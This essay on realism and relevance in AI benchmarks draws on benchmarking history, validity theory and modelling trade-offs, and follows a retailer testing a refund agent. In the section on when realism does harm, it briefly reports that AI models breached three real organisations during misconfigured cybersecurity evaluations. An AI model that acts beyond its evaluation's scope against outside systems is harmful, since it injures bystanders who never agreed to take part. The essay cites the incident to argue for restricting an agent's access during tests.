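# Relevance and realism in AI benchmarks

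## What realism and relevance mean for a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which people use to compare AI systems. *The Science of Systems Benchmarking* (Kounev, 2021) traces the word to a mark on a workbench that showed whether a piece was longer or shorter than it should be. Computer engineers adopted the word for tests of processors and databases, and machine-learning researchers now use it for collections of exam questions, programming problems or simulated office work. Most people who read a benchmark score care about the situation in the world that the benchmark stands in for, called the target setting, rather than the tasks themselves. When one benchmark is not enough for a decision, evaluators combine several into an evaluation suite.

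A benchmark cannot reproduce every feature of its target setting, so its builders must choose which ones to include. A good choice depends on what readers want to conclude from the score.

A hypothetical retailer is deciding whether to let an AI agent settle refund requests without human review. Its staff currently settle them by reading the customer's message, looking up the order and applying the returns policy. The agent is a language model that can look up orders and issue payments on its own. Before deciding, the retailer wants test results that bear on that choice.

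### The parts of a benchmark

The tasks are the individual problems, which for the retailer might include a refund request for a kettle that arrived cracked. The environment is whatever the system can read or act on while it works, such as a copy of the order database, the returns policy, and perhaps a simulated customer who answers questions. A language model by itself only produces text, so it also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act. Here the scaffold would turn the model's output into a database query or a payment. A scorer then converts what the system did into a score. The scorer can be a program that compares the payment with the correct amount, a person who reads the whole exchange, or a second model with grading instructions. Finally, a rule combines the task scores into a summary score, which is usually the only number people quote.

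Kounev (2020), in *Benchmarking Basics*, divides a computer benchmark a little differently, into workloads, metrics and a measurement methodology. Tasks and environment belong to the workload, and the scorer and summary score belong to the metrics. The scaffold fits less neatly, but computer engineers have long faced a similar choice between kit-based and specification-based benchmarks. A kit-based benchmark comes with the software that every participant must run. A specification-based benchmark gives only the required functions and expected results, and each participant writes an implementation. The kit is cheaper and quicker to run. The specification leaves room for inventive solutions, but it requires participants to develop an implementation and prove that it meets the requirements. An AI benchmark that supplies its own scaffold works like the kit, and helps a researcher who wants to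 compare models under equal conditions. The retailer will run one particular scaffold in its shop, so it needs a score for the model and that scaffold together.

Calculating a summary score also involves choices, which can change the ranking even when the servers and measurements stay the same. Kounev gives the running times of two equally important programs on three servers. Program A takes 10, 10 and 5 seconds on Servers 1, 2 and 3; program B takes 1,000, 500 and 1,000. Averaging each server's speedups over Server 2 on the two programs puts Server 3 first, with 1.25 against 1.0 for Server 2. With Server 3 as the reference, the same method puts Server 2 first, again with 1.25 against 1.0. The plain average of the running times also favours Server 2, at 255 seconds against 502.5 for Server 3, because program B takes so long that program A hardly affects the average.

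### Realism

Realism is resemblance between a test and the target setting in some stated respect, and the word is nearly meaningless if that respect isn't stated. GfxSpeak's *One size rarely fits all in benchmarks or shoes* gives an example from computer graphics, with two digital models of a car, one made by an animator and one by an engineer. They can look much alike on the screen but place entirely different loads on the graphics processor. The animator's car probably has elaborate textures and lighting over simple geometry, which keeps it easy to manipulate. The engineer's car likely has far more complex geometry, because exact dimensions matter. A test built on the animator's car would therefore resemble engineering work in appearance but not in what the chip has to compute.

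The retailer could run its agent on real customer messages with an invented order database, or on invented messages with a copy of the real database. Each test is realistic in one respect, and there is no common scale for adding up different kinds of realism. A designer who calls a test "more realistic" therefore has to specify in what respect, such as the wording of the requests or the errors in the database.

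### Relevance

Relevance is how well a score supports the conclusion its user wants to draw. A score's purpose is the decision or question it is supposed to inform, and the same score can be highly relevant to one purpose and worthless for another.

Engineers who measured computer speed argued about this well before anyone tested language models. *Database Benchmarks* (Darmont, 2017) restates four criteria for a good benchmark that the database researcher Jim Gray set out in the 1993 edition of his *Benchmark Handbook*. A benchmark should be relevant, which in Darmont's paraphrase means it deals with the aspects of performance that appeal to the largest number of potential users. It should also be portable, so that people can run it on different database systems, simple enough to be feasible without great resources, and scalable, so that it suits both small and large computers.

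Portability, simplicity and scalability make a test practical. Relevance is the criterion that affects how useful the result is, and the paraphrase ties it to popularity, which is a poor guide. Darmont himself notes that papers on data warehouses (databases organised for analysis) often report results on a well-known test called TPC-H, although its database is not laid out like a typical warehouse and its workload contains none of the multidimensional analytical queries that warehouses exist to answer. He complains that many researchers simply pick the best-known tool. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), the non-profit body that issues TPC-H, gives a better definition in its tutorial *Benchmarks*. It defines relevant as meaningful within the target domain, and adds that the more general a benchmark is, the less useful it is for anything in particular.

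The TPC and a second consortium, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), later agreed on a common account, which von Kistowski and others published in 2015 and which Kounev follows. In this account, relevance is how closely a benchmark's behaviour correlates with behaviours that interest its users. It has two dimensions: breadth, which SPEC (2016) defines as the size of the class of applications that the benchmark mimics, and degree, which is the closeness of the match. Kounev's example is a test of how fast a computer parses XML, a text format for structured data. Such a test may be highly relevant to XML parsing, somewhat relevant to the performance of a business application server, and not at all relevant to 3D game graphics. SPEC's general suite of processor tests, SPEC CPU2017, may be moderately relevant to a wide range of machines. Designers tend to gain one dimension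 at the expense of the other, because a test that applies widely is less meaningful for any single use.

This account combines two ideas. In SPEC's wording, the degree of relevance depends on resemblance. But Kounev also writes that the consumer of a result has to assess relevance in the context of the planned use, which depends on what conclusion the result supports. A benchmark can closely resemble one application and still not help someone who is planning for a different one. Usage is also inconsistent elsewhere. A 2006 list of six criteria, which InformIT reproduces in a text on performance measurement, includes "realistic" but not "relevant". If we call resemblance "realism" and support for the intended conclusion "relevance", we can ask whether, and when, more realism brings more relevance.

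Designers of AI benchmarks adopted the view that a test can be relevant without being a copy of anything. *BenchCouncil's View on Benchmarking AI and Other Emerging Workloads* (2019) calls for benchmarks that belong to a definite domain and draw their scenarios and data from real deployments. It also calls for benchmarks to distil the essential attributes of a workload, partly because a real application generally cannot move from one computer architecture to another. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* describes the aim as a microcosm that is useful for the broader problem and simple enough for researchers to make concrete and improve on. Neither text offers a general rule for identifying the essential attributes, which a designer cannot do without knowing the benchmark's purpose.

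### How the two come apart

The DBpedia benchmark tests database software with highly realistic queries. They come from the logs of the public query service for DBpedia, a public collection of structured facts drawn from Wikipedia. But the service interrupts long-running queries to stay responsive for its many users, so only small lookups are practical on it. LDBC's *Choke Point Based Benchmark Design* points out that the logs therefore contained only light queries, and that the benchmark poses almost no challenge for query optimisation, the part of a database system that finds an efficient way to answer a complicated question. The score is therefore of little use for choosing software for heavy analysis, though it might be quite useful for choosing software to run the DBpedia service itself. The benchmark is irrelevant only for certain purposes, but those are the ones that most interest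 developers of database systems.

The same problem applies to logs of real use in general, because they record what people did under the limits of the system they had. If the retailer's chat channel sends every awkward refund case to a telephone line, its chat logs are genuine but contain none of those cases.

An artificial test can be the more useful one. *The Case for Application-Specific Benchmarking* describes a change to a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. The standard version records the time whenever somebody reads a file. A news server, which hands out articles to many readers, doesn't critically need that record, so its operators could skip the update to save work. Three commonly used file-system benchmarks gave nearly indistinguishable results for the original and modified versions, which might suggest that the change was of little use.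 The researchers then wrote a benchmark to model a news workload. It reads 8,192 files of 16 kilobytes each to simulate users reading.

The test is clearly unrealistic in two ways: its articles are all exactly the same length, unlike those on any real server, and no actual readers take part. But every read triggers the update that the change removes, so any saving can show up in the result. The three standard benchmarks may well be better guides to a file system's performance in general, but they are unsuitable for someone who runs a news server and is deciding whether to make the change.

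In *The Art of Building a Good Benchmark* (2009), Karl Huppler, an IBM engineer who chaired the TPC, illustrates the misuse of a score with a cartoon exchange. Engineering announces that it has measured the fuel use of an idling truck, and Sales replies that this must tell them how fast the truck will travel when fully loaded. The measurement may be exact, and it is realistic, since trucks spend a fair amount of time idling. An owner could use it to work out what waiting at the depot costs. But it supports no conclusion about speed under load, and making the idling test more realistic, for example by running the cab heater, would not change that.

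Huppler describes a case of this kind. SPECjbb2005 measures how many business operations per second a server completes in Java, and its designers deliberately left out the network, storage, database and user interface. Somebody tried to use it to study how servers save power when they are only partly busy. Partly loading a machine with SPECjbb2005 means running fewer jobs than it has processors, so some processors worked at nearly full capacity while others stood idle. A real transactional system at moderate load does not behave like that, and the results differed from what a real system would have produced. SPEC's power measurement committee later modified the application to spread work across the whole machine at lower loads. The failure Huppler describes came from the unrealistic distribution of work, not from the missing database and network.

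Huppler wrote in the slides of his talk that designers must state clearly that a benchmark does not generalise beyond the scope for which they built it. He added that readers sometimes still wrongly assume that it does. The retailer would make this mistake if it tested its agent on courteous replies and took a high score as grounds for letting the agent issue payments.

### The vocabulary of validity

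Writers on AI evaluation have borrowed terms for these problems from psychology and educational testing. A construct is the ability or property that a designer intends to measure, such as reasoning. A criterion is the real-world outcome that the test stands in for, such as a correctly settled refund. When the criterion is slow or expensive to observe, evaluators measure something easier or cheaper instead, called a proxy. For instance, the retailer might check whether the agent's decision agrees with a clerk's without finding out whether the clerk was right.

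Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the construct and nothing else. A test of reasoning about the returns policy has little construct validity if agents fail mainly because they misread the order number format. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast the criterion, and an evaluator can establish it only by comparing scores with later outcomes.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. Ecological validity, in current usage, is the extent to which test conditions support conclusions about everyday conditions. A study can have either without the other, though people often treat them as the same. For example, many jury experiments have volunteers read a written transcript or summary in a classroom, which is very different from sitting through a trial. The result still has external validity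 if it holds with other cases, materials and settings.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity", meant something different by it. He studied cues, the observable signs from which people infer what they cannot observe. A cue's ecological validity is how informative it is about the property being inferred. In this sense, school grades have moderate ecological validity for predicting college grades. Kenneth Hammond objected in a 1998 essay that the later usage deprives Brunswik's term of its meaning.

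The objection affects more than terminology. If we treat a benchmark score as a cue in Brunswik's sense, its ecological validity is how well it indicates the outcome of interest, whatever the test looks like. That is close to predictive validity and to relevance. The later sense concerns how closely the test conditions resemble ordinary life, which is much closer to realism. When a developer calls a benchmark ecologically valid, a buyer still has to find out which of the two the developer has evidence for.

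## Why no evaluation can be realistic in every respect

A developer might hope to avoid choosing between kinds of realism by building a test that resembles the target setting in all of them. The case against this has four premises, which differ a good deal in strength:

1. Resemblance means nothing until somebody names the respects in which two things are alike, and the list of respects has no end.
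2. Some kinds of realism conflict with what makes a test usable, such as getting the same result twice.
3. "Real use" is many settings, so a test that matches one of them closely departs from the others.
4. A test needs a scorer, and it usually lacks the consequences that the same act would have in the world.

### Resemblance needs a stated respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that people use the notion of similarity to explain things it cannot explain. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", points out that any two things share at least one property and that no two things share all of them. So everything is similar to everything else if "similar" means sharing at least one property, and nothing is similar to anything else if it means sharing every property.

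Counting shared properties doesn't measure how realistic a test is. Goodman treats a property as membership of a class, and any group of things counts as a class. Suppose the universe contained only a real refund request, a test request and a kettle. The two requests would share exactly two classes, one containing just the two of them and one containing all three things. The real request and the kettle would also share exactly two. In a universe of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so by this count a test request is no more like a real request than a kettle is.

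Goodman agrees that some shared properties matter more than others, but says that their importance depends on the context and on who is comparing. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice the colour and shape of a suitcase, while the pilot cares mainly about its weight and the owner about where it is going. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third holds water with bright red vegetable dye. A thirsty person will group the first glass with the third. Similarly, a benchmark can look like its target setting but differ from it in the properties that matter for the evaluation.

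Goodman adds that once we name the respect, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. Saying that two requests are similar in mentioning a cracked kettle just means that both mention a cracked kettle. Readers can check a claim of realism by rewriting it without the word "realistic". "Realistic customer messages" might become "messages that customers sent in March", or "messages that a language model wrote and two employees found plausible".

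Goodman's hostility to similarity probably goes too far. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) draws on later work in psychology and cognitive science, including set-theoretic and geometrical accounts of similarity, and concludes that his critique has valuable insights but does not justify dismissing similarity. The argument about benchmarks relies only on the point that somebody has to choose which respects to compare and how to weigh them.

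Every test differs from real use in some respect, but some differences don't matter, such as the date of a request or the computer that stores it. Designers have to give up something they care about only when desirable properties of an evaluation conflict.

### Realism, precision and generality

Researchers who study human behaviour want a realistic context, precise measurement, and findings that hold generally across people. The psychologist Joseph McGrath (1989) argued that they cannot maximise all three at once, because getting more of one means giving up some of another.

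*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) summarizes McGrath's later work and compares the realism of common research methods. A field study in a workplace has the highest realism. A controlled experiment tends to have less because the researcher intrudes on the situation, and a survey can lose realism because people answer out of context. The paper adds that realism can, but does not always, conflict with precision and generality.

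The retailer would face the conflict if it wanted to measure how consistent its agent is. It would have to send the same message about the cracked kettle perhaps fifty times and count how often the agent's decision changed, but a real request arrives only once.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins had already made a parallel claim about mathematical models. He estimated that a faithful one-to-one model of interacting populations would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The equations would be too hard for even good computers to solve, and any solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us. Faster computers help with solving the equations but not with understanding the result. Similarly, if the retailer built a working replica of its whole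 business and the agent lost money in it, staff would still have to find out why.

Levins concluded that biologists cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together, and he described three ways of coping. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, modelling the short-term behaviour of one organism with parameters they could measure to get precise predictions. Physicists who entered the field mostly gave up realism, using general equations that left out time lags and much else and hoping the errors would be small or cancel out. Levins himself preferred to give up precision, so his models predicted only which of two quantities would be larger.

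Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober published an objection in 1993, which Plutynski (2006) describes in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*. They gave precise definitions of the terms Levins had used loosely. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it generates point predictions. Under these definitions, the three virtues need not conflict. For example, a population of size N that grows at a rate r can be modeled as dN/dt = rN. Adding a term for the effect of crowding gives dN/dt = rN + αN². The longer equation is more realistic because it takes account of one more variable, and it is no less general because it still covers every population the shorter one covers, with α set to zero.

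Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that he had denied only that modellers could maximise all three virtues together, not that they could increase them together. He pictured the available models as points in a region, with one virtue along each of two axes. A poor model, well inside the region, can be improved in both respects at once, but at the boundary any gain in one virtue reduces the other. This doesn't hold if the region is rectangular, because one corner is then best in both respects, and Levins placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that real models were like that. He also disputed the example, arguing that a biologist who adds a crowding term has to look for crowding and think about it, even if there turns out to be none, though zero may be just another number to a mathematician.

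This reply defends a weaker version of the claim. Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins by arguing that his thesis concerns the practice of building models and not just their formal properties. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, describes a related trade-off between models that researchers can test on the available data and models that apply widely. He calls it a relationship of attenuation, in which success at one aim tends to make the other harder, rather than a strict limit.

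For test designers, then, the conflict depends on the time, money and instruments they have. Many tests are also far from the point where improving one quality means giving up some of another. If the retailer's answer key contains mistakes, correcting them makes the scores both more precise and closer to the shop's real policy.

Levins also explains how extra detail can make a model less realistic. The statement that plants need nutrients is general but true, and a model can represent "nutrients" as a single variable. If the modeller replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model misrepresents plant growth because it leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. The retailer's test environment could go wrong in the same way. A single "pay refund" action is crude but adequate. If developers replace it with separate actions for gift cards and bank transfers but forget card payments,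 the environment becomes more detailed but less like the real shop.

### Repeatability, fairness and cost

Computer engineers faced these conflicts in practice. According to Huppler, benchmark designers give up some relevance to make results repeatable, fair to different systems, verifiable and economical.

Any test that changes its own data is hard to repeat. After a database benchmark adds and updates records, the next run's queries may take longer and return different results. Disks also respond differently depending on how they were used before. One remedy is to reload the data for each run. Another is to run the application several times beforehand until the system settles down, which Huppler describes as "Not real, but perhaps consistent". He also describes a "sanitary" database, where updates go only to columns that no query reads and new records get keys that no query looks up. The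 system still does the work of writing, but the changes don't affect later query results.

The retailer faces the same problem, because a refund changes the order record. On a second run, the agent would find that the cracked kettle had already been refunded. Restoring the database before every request fixes that and lets the retailer compare two agents fairly. But in the shop, an agent that wrongly marks an order as closed makes the customer's next message harder to handle, and a test that restores the record each time misses how such errors build up.

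Making a benchmark fair can also make it less realistic. A benchmark that relies heavily on the newest features penalises strong products that haven't optimised all of them yet, while one that avoids new features may test only what all products have in common. Huppler advises either aiming at a broad range of systems, which means giving up some custom and leading-edge features, or declaring openly that the benchmark is for a limited range. Verification can require a simpler benchmark too, since people have more confidence in results that are easier to check. An expensive benchmark can still be a strong one, but few firms will publish scores without a great incentive, so there will be fewer results to compare.

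Liao and Xiao apply the argument about cost to language models. They distinguish context realism (how well a test represents the situation of use) from human requirement realism (how well its measures represent what people in that situation need). Their example is a tool that summarises a user's emails and chats so that the user can reply. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps with writing the next message.

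The cheapest test compares the model's summary with a reference summary, perhaps a preview sentence that a journalist wrote for a news article. This test is poor in both respects, because the text is not a chat and a match with one reference doesn't capture the three needs. Paying people to rate the summaries covers more kinds of quality, but a rater who answers a generic question about fluency knows nothing about the reply the user has to write. A field study with real users is the most realistic method and the most expensive. Simulated users are in between on realism and expense, and Liao and Xiao want researchers to validate them against data from real users.

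They call this a coarse mapping and do not put figures on the costs, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much realism a given budget should buy. They suggest that a cheap test is acceptable for filtering out weak candidates early in development, and that it may be enough for academic work on a new algorithm. An organisation about to release a system widely would be irresponsible to rely on cheap tests alone.

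### Car emissions on the road

European regulators made this kind of trade when they began testing cars' emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Every model therefore faces the same conditions, and accurate stationary instruments measure the exhaust. But people do not drive in that pattern, and cars often emitted more on ordinary roads, in some cases because they could detect the laboratory test.

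A road test includes hills, traffic and weather, but it is less controlled than a laboratory test because no two drives are the same. The car also has to carry its measuring instruments, which are less precise than those in a laboratory. The regulators therefore let a car pass the road test even if it exceeded the laboratory limit by a certain amount.

Suppose the limit is 100 units and the tolerance is 30. A car that emits 95 will pass even if the portable instrument wrongly reads 115, which is the purpose of the tolerance. But a car that emits 120 will also pass if the instrument reads correctly. A realistic test with imprecise instruments can therefore be more lenient towards some cars than an artificial test would be. The change was still reasonable, because the public breathes what cars emit on roads, and measuring emissions precisely under the wrong conditions does little to protect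 people.

### Real use is many settings

Realism would conflict with precision and with keeping costs down even if everyone used a system in the same way. But Liao and Xiao observe that developers now offer a single general-purpose model for uses as different as answering questions, helping people write and analysing documents. People who build applications on the model have to decide whether it suits their particular use.

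*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a large collection of benchmarks, attaches a scenario to each test, such as summarising news in English. Liao and Xiao welcome the idea but want scenarios based on common uses of language models, whereas HELM took its scenarios from tasks that language researchers study. Even a well-chosen scenario includes people with different needs. An editor who wants one sentence for a front page and an analyst who wants every figure are both summarising news in English, and no single reference summary can be realistic for both.

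One way to make a model more realistic is to ask a narrower question. Levins gives the example of the growth equation dN/dt = rN, which is very unrealistic as a general description of populations. Bacteriologists still use it to tell species apart, but they give up generality for realism and precision by applying it only to the phase of growth in which it holds by definition.

The retailer could likewise test its agent only on small kitchen appliances. But requests to that one department still change over the year. In January many may concern unwanted presents, and by July most may concern faults. A test that matches January's mix of requests will be unrealistic for July, and a test that matches the whole year's mix won't match either month.

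How much this premise matters depends on who wants the score. A public benchmark with thousands of readers cannot match most of their settings. The retailer only has to match its own, which is much easier, and the difficulty nearly disappears if its question is narrow enough.

### Scorers and missing consequences

Each kind of scorer is practical only for certain tasks, so the choice of scorer affects what a test can contain.

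MirrorCode, a benchmark that Tom Adamczewski works on at Epoch AI, tests whether an AI system can rebuild an existing program from its documentation without seeing the source code. The system may run the original program as often as it likes. Because the original defines correct behaviour in every case, the system can measure its own progress, and the result can be checked exactly by a program. Software developers rarely get such a complete specification, since customers who already have a working program seldom need to commission another version of it.

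Biologists make similar choices in the laboratory. Levins notes that they use temperature to stand for environmental conditions in general, because humidity is harder to control.

Benchmarks can include messier work if they use human graders. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website, each with a finished piece of work that the customer accepted. Graders look at the AI system's version and decide whether it would probably have satisfied the customer, which they have to guess because they didn't commission the job.

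Designers also tend to make tasks self-contained so that they can score them. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, makes this point about GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from many kinds of digital work. The system receives the documents it needs and usually produces a single document, whereas an employee might first have to find out who has the documents.

Adamczewski suspects that long, complicated real tasks may be inherently difficult to turn into a benchmark. He says that in 2020 he would have predicted that systems able to answer half of the questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, would affect the economy much more than they did. Burnham is more optimistic. He thinks a high score on GPQA is good evidence that a system can answer self-contained science questions of that sort, and that the benchmark was never meant to show anything else. He is right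 about that, but this defends GPQA only as a test of such questions. It gives no reason to think that a benchmark could capture the rest of a scientist's job.

This premise has partial exceptions. When Google's system took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, the official judges graded its anonymously submitted solutions by the same process they used for the pupils, so the scorer was entirely real. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems goes further by using unsolved problems whose solutions mathematicians want, so success has a real consequence. But a program must be able to verify each solution, and Burnham admits that this makes the selection of problems somewhat unnatural.

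Most tests have no such consequences. In the retailer's test, no money leaves the account, no customer disputes a decision with the bank, and nobody posts online that the agent gives in if you mention a lawyer.

### When realism does harm

Giving an evaluation real consequences can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike a sealed copy of a network, the real internet contains bystanders who have not agreed to take part.

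Liao and Xiao discuss burdens on researchers and study participants, but here the burdens fell on outsiders. Even with enough money, giving an agent live access is not always worthwhile. In some respects an evaluation ought to be less realistic than it could be. The retailer's test agent, for example, should not be able to reach the real payment system.

### Replays and trial deployments

Replaying recorded messages from real customers can make a test almost fully realistic when the system's output cannot influence what happens next. If the retailer only wanted to sort incoming messages into refunds and complaints, last month's messages would make a very realistic test.

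A refund conversation is different, because the agent's replies affect the customer's. Suppose the clerk in the log asked for a photograph of the kettle and the customer sent one. If the agent instead asks when the crack appeared, the log contains no answer. The retailer must then invent one, end the test there, or make the agent follow the clerk's side of the conversation, and each of these departs from real use. The retailer also has to restore the order database to its state on the day of the request. And the clerk's decision, as recorded in the log, is sometimes wrong.

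Even a perfect record covers only the past. Goodman says that the future will resemble the past, but that he cannot say in what way. We can draw a curve through all the measurements on a graph and any later point we choose, so whatever comes next will continue the earlier pattern in some sense. Last year's messages are good evidence about next year's only if they stay alike in the respects that affect refunds, and a new returns policy would immediately make them differ.

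A stronger objection is that the retailer could put the agent to work for a month, with real customers, real money and real consequences. For many decisions such a trial is the best evidence available, and a retailer that has run the cheaper tests first would be sensible to run one.

But the retailer wants to know how the agent will perform in the years after the trial, when conditions will be different. During the trial, staff will probably watch the agent more closely than they will later, and customers won't yet have learned how to exploit it. A trial also doesn't allow a controlled comparison of rival agents on the same request, because each request goes to only one of them.

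A trial with real customers can also miss rare errors. Suppose the agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous mistake on each request. A trial with 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including at least one such mistake, because the chance of avoiding it every time is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. If the mistake occurs, it harms a real customer or the retailer. An artificial test could include a hundred requests of the kind that could trigger the mistake without harming anyone.

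A trial is realistic in every respect if the retailer only wants to know how the agent performs during the month of the trial, because the trial is then the target setting itself. In that case, though, the trial is not a proxy for another setting, and the retailer has its answer only once the month is over.

### What the argument does and does not excuse

The argument supports two claims. One is trivial, that no test is identical to its target setting. This follows from Goodman's first observations and is true of both the best and the worst benchmarks, so it cannot justify anything about either. A developer who answers criticism by saying that no benchmark is perfect has not addressed the criticism.

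The substantial claim is that designers must sometimes give up one kind of realism to gain something else. This claim can justify a particular departure from realism, but only if the designer says what the gain is and why a smaller departure would not have achieved it. Restoring the retailer's database before each request meets this condition because it lets the retailer compare agents fairly. Using only well-spelled messages because an employee happened to write them that way does not meet it, since the retailer has real messages in its files and nobody benefits from the neater ones. In Levins's picture, a test that uses only the neater messages is well inside the region, where it can still improve in several respects at once.

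Orzack and Sober worried that talk of trade-offs would make the choice of a model a matter of taste, with each kind of model judged only by its own standards. Plutynski agrees that this would be a good reason to reject Levins's view, but denies that the view has this consequence, since different models are used to answer different questions. Likewise, a departure from realism in a benchmark is a mistake, even if it has a real benefit, when it removes what the evaluator needs to find out. Restoring the database helps when ranking two agents, but it prevents the evaluator from learning whether an agent's errors build up over a week. An experiment can sometimes show whether a departure affects the scores.

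When no single model is enough, Levins recommended studying a problem with several that share a core assumption but simplify everything else differently, and trusting the results on which they agree. He called the truth found this way "the intersection of independent lies". The retailer could do this with its two partly realistic tests, one using real messages and the other a copy of the real order database. If the agent pays out after the returns deadline in both, neither the invented messages in one nor the invented database in the other is likely to be the whole explanation. However, comparing the tests can't reveal the effect of a simplification they share. If neither involves a customer with money at stake, for example, the retailer won't learn from them how the agent copes with one.

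## Stating the decision that the score must support

Whether a departure from realism matters depends on what the evaluator needs to find out, so the first step in building an evaluation is to write that down. A useful statement names who decides, what their options are, what result would change their choice, and what would follow from a wrong answer. The evaluator then adds the claim that the score has to support and the assumptions that connect the score to that claim.

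### The retailer's statement

At the retailer, the head of customer service decides. She can let the agent settle refund requests alone, or she can keep the clerks.

Her threshold depends on costs. Suppose a clerk costs £1.50 per request and gets 2% of requests wrong, and a wrong decision costs £50 on average, whoever makes it. If the agent costs almost nothing to run, letting it work alone is cheaper when

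agent's error rate × £50 < £1.50 + (2% × £50)

which means an error rate below 5%. The agent could therefore make more than twice as many mistakes as the clerks and still save money. If she finds that unacceptable, she has probably left something out of the £50, such as customers who never come back. It is better to discover this before anyone has seen a score.

The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If she approves an agent that really gets 9% of requests wrong, the retailer loses £2 per request and some customers don't get money they are owed. If she rejects an agent with a 3% error rate, the retailer misses the chance to save £1 per request, but no customer is worse off.

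The scores she needs also depend on her options. If one option were to let the agent settle only requests under £40, she would need separate error rates for small and large requests, which a single overall score doesn't provide.

*What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) contrasts two ways of judging a simulation model. Classical statistics applies absolute standards, such as requiring a statistically significant correlation with historical data whatever the model is for. Decision theory uses the value of information, which is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be with the information than without it.

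Suppose the head of customer service thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent's error rate is 3% and a 40% chance that it is 9%, and the shop gets 100,000 requests a year. Automating would gain £100,000 a year if the rate is 3% and lose £200,000 if it is 9%. That is an expected loss of £20,000, so without a test she would keep the clerks. A perfect test would let her automate only if the error rate is 3%, which is worth £60,000 a year on average (60% of £100,000). No test can be worth more than that to her, and a test that couldn't change her decision is worth nothing to her, however realistic it is.

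### From the score to the decision

Educational testers have a method for listing the assumptions that link a score to a decision. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks them to set out every inference from the test performance to the conclusion in an "interpretation and use argument", and then to evaluate each one. He discusses four kinds of inference: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the method to machine-learning benchmarks.

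Suppose the agent handles 400 test requests and a grader marks 12 of them wrong, an error rate of 3%. The retailer's argument would run as follows:

1. **Scoring.** The agent really made 12 errors. This assumes that the grader applied the returns policy correctly.
2. **Generalisation.** The agent would get about 3% wrong on any number of requests of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are sufficient for this: the test cases are independent of the system, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.
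3. **Extrapolation.** The agent would do about as well on real requests in the shop. This assumes, among other things, that the simulated customers behave enough like real ones.
4. **Decision.** The agent should work alone, because its error rate is below 5%.

The number of requests needed depends on the threshold. With 12 errors in 400 requests, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the result doesn't quite rule out that the agent is too poor to use. With 30 errors in 1,000, the interval is about 2.1% to 4.3%. If the threshold had been 10%, 400 requests would have been plenty.

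The decision inference needs its own support. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the decision rule reflects the costs and benefits of acting, treats relevant subgroups fairly, and has no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with other rules. The error rate could be 3% overall but 15% among customers who write in a second language. Once customers learn that the agent accepts any claim about a cracked kettle, more of them may make false claims.

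Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion fails if any one of them does. Evaluators should therefore work on the weakest inference. If the retailer doubts that its simulated customers are lifelike, running another 600 simulated requests would narrow the confidence interval but would not show whether the customers are lifelike. When the evidence for an assumption stays weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion. The retailer might claim only that the agent handles requests about small appliances well enough.

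Some measurement theorists would argue separately for what a score means and for what people do with it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" covers both concerns even though they are incompatible. Freiesleben and Zezulka keep both in one framework but agree that supporting one does not establish the other. The retailer could accept that the agent's error rate is 3% and still keep its clerks, for example because it needs people who can take over when the agent fails. The terminology matters little to someone building a suite, as long as they state the decision as a separate step in the argument and give separate evidence for it.

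### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have reached a similar position about scientific models. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker develops the view that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for particular purposes, and asks how this differs from judging how accurately it represents its target. The difference is much like the one between relevance and realism.

For example, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. They didn't have to decide whether those models were good or bad overall.

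Similarly, the retailer's single "pay refund" action may be enough to test whether the agent approves the right requests, but not whether the money goes back to the right card.

This approach is harder to apply when one group makes the instrument and another uses it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool for evaluation when different people generate and use the data. This is usually the situation with benchmarks, since most people who cite a score did not build the test. A benchmark's builder can't foresee every purpose, and users often can't check how the builder chose the tasks. Documentation helps users compare the builder's choices with their own decision statement, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected.

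### Claims about outcomes and claims about abilities

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim someone wants to make. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, then states it explicitly and checks whether the evidence supports it. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured.

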